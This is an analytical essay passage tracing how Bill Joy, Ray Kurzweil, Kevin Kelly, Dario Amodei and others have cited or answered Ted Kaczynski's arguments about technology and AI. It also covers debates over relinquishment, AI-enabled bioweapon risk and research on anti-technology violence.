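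Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible. Kurzweil has a reputation as an optimist, but Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about how much technology to relinquish. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil calls Kaczynski's wish to renounce all technology "neither desirable nor feasible". He thinks giving up whole fields is also untenable. Nanotechnology, for example, results from miniaturisation across many industries, so there is no central project to shut down. He argues that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise, and would deprive the sick of future treatments.

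Kurzweil prefers what he calls fine-grained relinquishment. Engineers would agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Other replicators would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with people who broke the rules.

Kurzweil again quotes Kaczynski to support his case, this time the claim that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich economy. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled but disagrees with Kaczynski about which are greater. His own proposals, however, show that the entanglement has limits, since a rule against devices that replicate in the wild would not affect most of chemistry and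 medicine.

Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. By his estimate, software defences have kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers, and he expects people to respond far more intensely to replicators that can kill. They probably would, but they might still respond too late, and deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed the way lost files can be restored from a backup. Kurzweil also concedes that the central server, his best safeguard, would not work for biology. It would therefore not protect against engineered germs, which he expected to become a danger sooner than nanotechnology.

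Max More, a philosopher who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, was much harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he calls relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argues that six billion people would never agree to it, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the research, they would have no defence against the rest. He adds that billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the technology might cure. More also scolds Joy for not doing his reading, but he makes a mistake of his own when he says that Joy overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec, because Kurzweil was talking to Searle.

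The strength of More's first argument depends on the odds. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent. Suppose a worldwide agreement would remove a 30 per cent risk entirely, but an attempt to reach one has only a 1 per cent chance of success. The attempt would do more harm than good if failure raised the risk by even a third of a percentage point. If the chance of success were 50 per cent, the attempt would be worth making even if failure raised the risk to almost 60 per cent.

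More puts the chance of success at practically zero, and the history of nuclear weapons supports him. He is less convincing on the harm of failure, because countries can give up a weapon and keep working on defences against it, as the 1972 treaty allows. The real disagreement is over whether those defences would be good enough. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and neither More nor Kurzweil shows that he was wrong.

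Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment in a magazine column. He argued that people have always been bad at judging where technology is going, so they should not give any of it up based on reason alone. Kurzweil then debated this argument with him in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, answering that nobody needs to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in giving every college biology laboratory the means to make new germs.

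Kurzweil has the stronger argument in this exchange, because people who can't tell where a technology is going can't be confident that it is safe. Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same because the ratio of good to evil people does. But even if that ratio holds, the harm can grow if each evil person can do a thousand times more damage, which is what Joy feared.

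### What became of the quotation, and of the essay

Some of the early attention to Joy's essay focused on Kaczynski. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, from March 2000, complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation when Joy's main concern was self-replication. It did not name them. The article took the essay seriously, but considered the inspections Joy proposed impractical and doubted that a world of robots would come in our lifetimes, if at all.

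Joy's best-known critics did not fault him for quoting Kaczynski. Kurzweil could hardly have done so, since he had printed the passage first. More is harsh about much else but never mentions Kaczynski, and neither does the exchange with Dertouzos. Brown and Duguid compared Joy's essay with the nuclear hopes and fears of the 1950s, but described him as "no luddite".

Kaczynski and his publisher made more use of the connection. In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski (2010) names Joy among the respectable people who feared technological progress, to show that his own view was "not an eccentric opinion". He acknowledges that Joy was thinking mainly of physical disaster and machines replacing people, and complains that no conventionally published writer had accepted the need for collapse.

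The publisher, Feral House, was less careful. Its note at the front of the book says that Kurzweil and Joy had "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, and quotes Joy's admission with two changes that remove the limits he had carefully placed on his agreement. The note replaces "this single passage", in which Joy saw merit, with "[Kaczynski's writing]". It also omits, without an ellipsis, the sentence calling Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane.

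Later judgements of the essay have varied with the state of the technology. In 2003, Reiss called it "a Cassandra cry" in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a *Wired* interview with Joy. James Pethokoukis, an American writer who favours faster technological progress, disagreed in the spring of 2024. His *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* denies that Joy was prescient, arguing that the nanobots never came and that gene editing looks more promising than frightening. Of the critics, he also comes closest to using Kaczynski against Joy, saying that conspiracy theorists turn to the essay much as they turn to the manifesto.

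Pethokoukis suspects that the essay did harm. The American government's nanotechnology programme began in 2000 and never pursued the molecular machines that Drexler had imagined, possibly because of fears like Joy's. Pethokoukis offers no evidence for this link. If he is right, however, the absence of nanobots is weak evidence about whether Joy's warning was sound, because the warning would have helped prevent them.

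In 2024 he wrote that AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about its effects, and that people might turn out to be unnecessary "at least as workers". AI has advanced a great deal since, so his assessment is already dated. Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent robots has not yet arrived, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's essay in 2026.

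## How writers on AI have used Kaczynski since 2009

Kurzweil and Joy reprinted the machine passage because they thought it contained a serious argument. Some later writers have answered that argument at length. Others are less interested in it and cite Kaczynski as a stage in the history of an idea, as an example of a dangerous person, or as an embarrassment to people with similar views.

### Kelly and Moen answer him

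In February 2009 Kevin Kelly published a long essay, *The Unabomber Was Right*, on his website, The Technium. "Technium" is Kelly's word for technology as a whole, which he thinks behaves more like an organism than a collection of gadgets, taking resources for its own growth regardless of what people want. He credited Kaczynski with seeing this but wrote that the bombings were wrong, partly because technology gives people more freedom than they would have without it.

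Kurzweil let readers judge Kaczynski's argument before they saw his name, but Kelly's readers saw the name first, and many read no further. After recommending Kelly's essay, Boing Boing (2009) added an update noting that Kelly disagreed with Kaczynski, because many commenters hadn't "bothered to read the essay before weighing in".

Kelly quoted the manifesto at length again in his book *What Technology Wants*. Friends and colleagues had advised him not to mention the Unabomber at all, and some were deeply upset that he did. Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants* reproduces a passage in which Kelly says he was "utterly dismayed" that one of the most astute analyses he had found came from a murderer. He says he quotes it because Kaczynski argues for technology's independence succinctly, often better than Kelly can, and because he knows no better example of a view many sceptics hold. The second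 reason is the better one, since a writer who wants to answer an opponent has to quote him. The first is mostly convenience, since Kelly could have quoted Jacques Ellul, who was not a murderer and from whom Kaczynski took much of his critique.

Moen worried more than Kelly did about rewarding the bombings. He concedes at the start of his 2018 paper in *Bioethics* that nobody should help make violence an effective way to spread ideas. But Kaczynski's ideas were already widely known, and the recent television series *Manhunt: Unabomber* had drawn new attention to them. Moen allows that it might have been best if few people knew of them, but he thinks the worst situation is for everybody to know them without anybody criticising them carefully. The only academic philosopher who had discussed them in any detail was David Skrbina, who had exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and called him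 "a revolutionary for our time", but did not endorse his calls for violence.

The publishers could not have used this defence in 1995, when they were deciding whether to give Kaczynski an audience. It works only for writers who criticise his ideas. Another weakness is that each new discussion makes the ideas a little better known and so gives the next writer a better excuse.

Moen also argues that philosophers can discourage terrorism by showing exactly where a terrorist's reasoning fails, and that in many cases this would work better than condemnation or threats of retaliation. He gives no example of anyone dissuaded this way. Such criticism might reach an undecided reader who finds the manifesto persuasive, but it would do little to dissuade one who mainly admires the bombings.

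Moen compares Kaczynski with two philosophers who want to use technology to improve human beings, and this comparison is the part of the paper most useful to the debate on AI. Nick Bostrom fears an arms race in which people use powerful AI before they know how to handle it. Julian Savulescu, writing with Ingmar Persson, argues that human beings evolved to live in small tribes armed with spears and clubs, and that their aggression and short-sightedness could be catastrophic with modern weapons. Moen writes that Savulescu and Kaczynski both see a mismatch between people and the future, but that Kaczynski finds the fault in the future rather than in people.

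Bostrom and Savulescu propose very different remedies from Kaczynski's. Both want more research on threats to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation. Savulescu also favours more surveillance and "moral enhancement", which means making people more cooperative and empathetic by social or, if possible, biological means. Kaczynski would have strongly objected to this, since the manifesto warns against engineering people to suit a technological society.

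### Crawford's quiz

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, found the machine passage in Kelly's essay and turned it into a quiz. He replaced "machines" with "AI", left out the author's name and invited readers to guess it. In The Roots of Progress' *Quote quiz answer*, he named Kaczynski and said he did not want to discredit the argument by associating it with a terrorist. He wanted to show how old the idea was. Kaczynski had published it in the 1990s, long before modern neural networks, and others had expressed a version of it long before computers.

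Crawford thinks this shows that a person can reach the view without evidence from present-day AI systems. That could count in the argument's favour, because the argument depends on how people delegate, which anyone could observe in 1995. It could also mean that people will go on believing it whatever AI turns out to be like. The way to find out is to check the argument's individual steps, for example by asking whether organisations that rely on software still employ anyone who could manage without it.

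The change of wording is fair in a quiz, but it makes Kaczynski seem more far-sighted than he was. Readers in the 2020s associate "AI" with particular products that Kaczynski did not describe. The original passage is about "vast, highly organized systems of machines" doing all the work.

Crawford then endorses Kelly's reply to the manifesto, which points out that Kaczynski's prison cell was larger, cleaner and warmer than his cabin, with running water and a much better library. Kelly adds that the cabin was full of things Kaczynski had bought, such as boots, sweatshirts, food and plastic buckets, and that billions of people are trying to leave homes like it. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends life in a cabin, but it doesn't address the passage Crawford used for his quiz, which is about whether people could switch the machines off. If even Kaczynski still depended on bought goods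 after 25 years of trying to live without them, that is some evidence that he was right about dependence.

### Amodei and the separation of skill from motive

Dario Amodei uses Kaczynski as an example, but Amodei's argument depends little on Kaczynski's ideas. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Joy at length on the danger that new technologies could bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", not on the drift into dependence.

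Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to commit mass murder. He names Kaczynski as probably the most famous exception, and also cites Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He fears that AI will give a disturbed loner without expertise the abilities of a trained virologist by guiding them through a complicated process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer.

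Some invented numbers show which part of the argument matters most. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 10,000 of them have the skill to make a biological weapon. One in a million skilled people wants to use such a weapon, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The country then has about a one in a hundred chance of having anyone with both the skill and the motive. If AI gives everyone the skill, the country has about 100 such people.

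If skilled people were just as likely as others to want to kill, the country would start with 0.1 dangerous people instead of 0.01, and AI would still raise the number to 100. Amodei's suggestion that skill and motive tend not to go together makes the proportional increase larger, but the argument works without it, because the danger comes mainly from the rise in the number of people with the skill, from 10,000 to 10 million.

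In a footnote, Amodei responds to the objection that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He argues that if an attack is difficult, the people who succeed will be capable, even if many less capable people would have liked to try. He points to school shootings, which require little ability, as a crime that people with little ability commit.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI in this way may not want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. In the invented country, if only one in a hundred of those with the motive would persist, the number of dangerous people falls from 100 to one. Amodei would bet that attacks won't happen as soon as they become possible, but he considers this weak protection, since the motive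 "only has to materialize once".

Kaczynski fits Amodei's argument less well than Amodei suggests. He had given up his career nine years before his first bomb, so he had no promising future to protect, and a doctorate in mathematics does not teach anyone to build bombs. His persistence set him apart. He kept building bombs for 17 years, and AI would not necessarily give a disturbed loner that kind of patience. His case is better evidence that such a motive can last than that expertise makes people dangerous.

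In another footnote, Amodei says that he read Joy's essay when it came out and that it had "a profound impact" on him. He calls it surprisingly prescient, but he found it too pessimistic then and still does. He also rejects giving up whole areas of technology, and his own proposals are closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. He wants AI companies to block their models from helping with biological weapons, suppliers of synthetic genes to screen their orders, and governments to begin with transparency rules and add narrow laws as evidence of danger becomes clearer. Like Joy, he takes some encouragement from the treaties against biological weapons.

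### Sagar's charge, and the reply

In *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, which UnHerd published on 26 November, Sagar (2026) criticises present-day rationalism by connecting it with Kaczynski. Rationalism here means an online movement whose members try to reason more rigorously and often worry about AI. Sagar argues that something has gone badly wrong with any worldview "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber".

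Two views can share many premises and still differ greatly. Someone can accept every step of Kaczynski's argument that people will drift into dependence on machines and conclude that power companies should keep their staff in practice. His call for revolution also depends on beliefs about collapse and reform that are not in the machine passage. Bostrom and Savulescu share several of his worries but none of those beliefs.

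Some people share Kaczynski's conclusion but reject his methods. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a movement that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. The movement is called Anti-Tech Revolution, which is also the title of Kaczynski's 2016 book. The article also describes the campaigns Pause AI and Stop AI as reflecting "genuine public concern, not extremism".

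Sagar's charge is stronger when the missing premise is about violence. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone, and who also believes that any act is permissible to prevent this, has an argument for murder. Communities that admire people for following an argument wherever it leads have good reason to watch for that second belief. New Humanist connects at least seven deaths with the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community, which is serious for a group that size. But starting with killers and looking for their intellectual connections cannot show that a movement makes its members more violent, because it leaves out the members who never hurt anyone.

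Sagar also reports a more sympathetic use of Kaczynski. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Sagar writes that one of "Uncle Ted's" letters went viral that week for predicting that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

The letter's appeal is easy to understand, since Kaczynski had been a professional mathematician and was writing about his own field. Its prediction is closer to his complaint about the power process than to the machine passage. It has little to do with the latter, because mathematicians could lose their place to AI even if people could still switch it off. But the manifesto counts science as a surrogate activity, so by his own account mathematicians would lose only a substitute for the kind of struggle he thought people really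 needed.

### Why the unease has grown

For a long time, writers who cited Kaczynski were uneasy mainly about his bombings. They now also have to consider how his admirers might act.

Much of the change came with Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Mangione had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas on Goodreads in January 2024. According to Sagar, Mangione complained in private journals that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing was a mistake because it would put off ordinary people, and thought targeted assassinations would work better. Sagar accepts that probably nobody will ever know how much Kaczynski directly influenced Mangione.

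Thompson ran a health insurer, so the killing was not an attack on technology. Sagar describes the journals as criticising Kaczynski's choice of victims. Moen's criticism of Kaczynski's argument has little to offer a reader like that, who treats the bombings as a campaign to improve on. Amodei observes in a footnote that murderers tend to copy the methods of famous murderers. If he is right, Kaczynski's fame is dangerous whatever people think of his essay.

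A case in Italy has a more direct link to Kaczynski. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, relaying reporting by The Guardian, mentions the arrest of an Italian Instagram influencer over an alleged plot to carry out anti-technology attacks inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, says the arrest took place in Rome around the beginning of April 2026 and that the suspect allegedly ran a page with more than 200,000 followers. Lubrano lists several other attacks from the first half of 2026, including a shooting and the sabotage of power supplies, but reports a link to Kaczynski only in the Rome case.

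Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, has done much of the research on anti-technology extremism, the term for ideologies that justify violence against technology or the people who build it. Introducing the book *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) argued that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence. He finds such ideas among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who disagree about much else but see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) finds the same view in a revived anarchist magazine and in statements claiming responsibility for attacks on technology companies' infrastructure and suppliers. This view closely resembles Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. People who believe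 that have a reason to attack a power line or a data centre even if they have no particular complaint about the target.

Lubrano thinks this violence has been growing quietly for years. That may be true, but there is little evidence for it. Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has compiled a comprehensive worldwide database of such attacks and that researchers have misclassified many of them. They have often listed Kaczynski, for example, as an environmentalist. Without a consistent count, it is hard to tell whether the attacks have increased or are just getting more attention.

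In November 2026 GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, published *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, which called Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. The paper distinguishes movements whose whole aim is to destroy technology from older extremist movements that borrow anti-technology ideas for other ends. It argues that social media may lead people from either kind of material towards violence. It also cites a 2026 study that found a "robust association" among American adults between fear of technology and support for political violence.

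An association like this can be real and still be of little use in judging any one person. Suppose that 4 per cent of people who fear technology support political violence, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. The fearful would be twice as likely to support it, but 96 per cent of them would not. The figures also would not show that fear was the cause. People who distrust every institution might both fear AI and approve of violence, and people already drawn to violence might settle on AI as a reason for it. Telling a researcher that violence is justified is also very different from committing it.

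Recent surveys provide a rough check on the idea that fear of AI is pushing the public towards violence. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey which found that fear of AI had risen, and that Americans feared its possible effects on politics or the economy more than they feared climate change. Yet the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* reports that support for political violence fell in mid-2026. Dolan's *Support for political violence drops across the board* (2026) describes a fall across the ideological spectrum in people's willingness to harm others physically. If fear of AI strongly influenced the whole population, support for violence should have risen, unless something else reduced it by more. But national surveys are little help in studying the few people who might actually attack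 someone.

Jordyn Abrams, who wrote GNET's analysis and works at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and quotes Amodei in support. Amodei does warn against quasi-religious talk of doom, but for a different reason. He thinks it provoked a political backlash that made sensible regulation harder. Avoiding exaggeration is reasonable, but an accurate warning can still be alarming. Amodei writes in his own essay that AI could help someone kill millions of people, which will frighten many readers however soberly he puts it.

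Lubrano is more concerned about what happens to peaceful critics. Lubrano argues that people who campaign over lost jobs, data centres or the risk that AI could destroy humanity have legitimate concerns, and that treating them as a security threat helps the most radical groups, who can then say that nobody listens to peaceful objections. Sagar's use of Kaczynski carries the same risk. Telling people who worry about AI that they are nearly Unabombers will not make them worry less, and it may lead the few who are tempted by violence to overestimate how many others are too.
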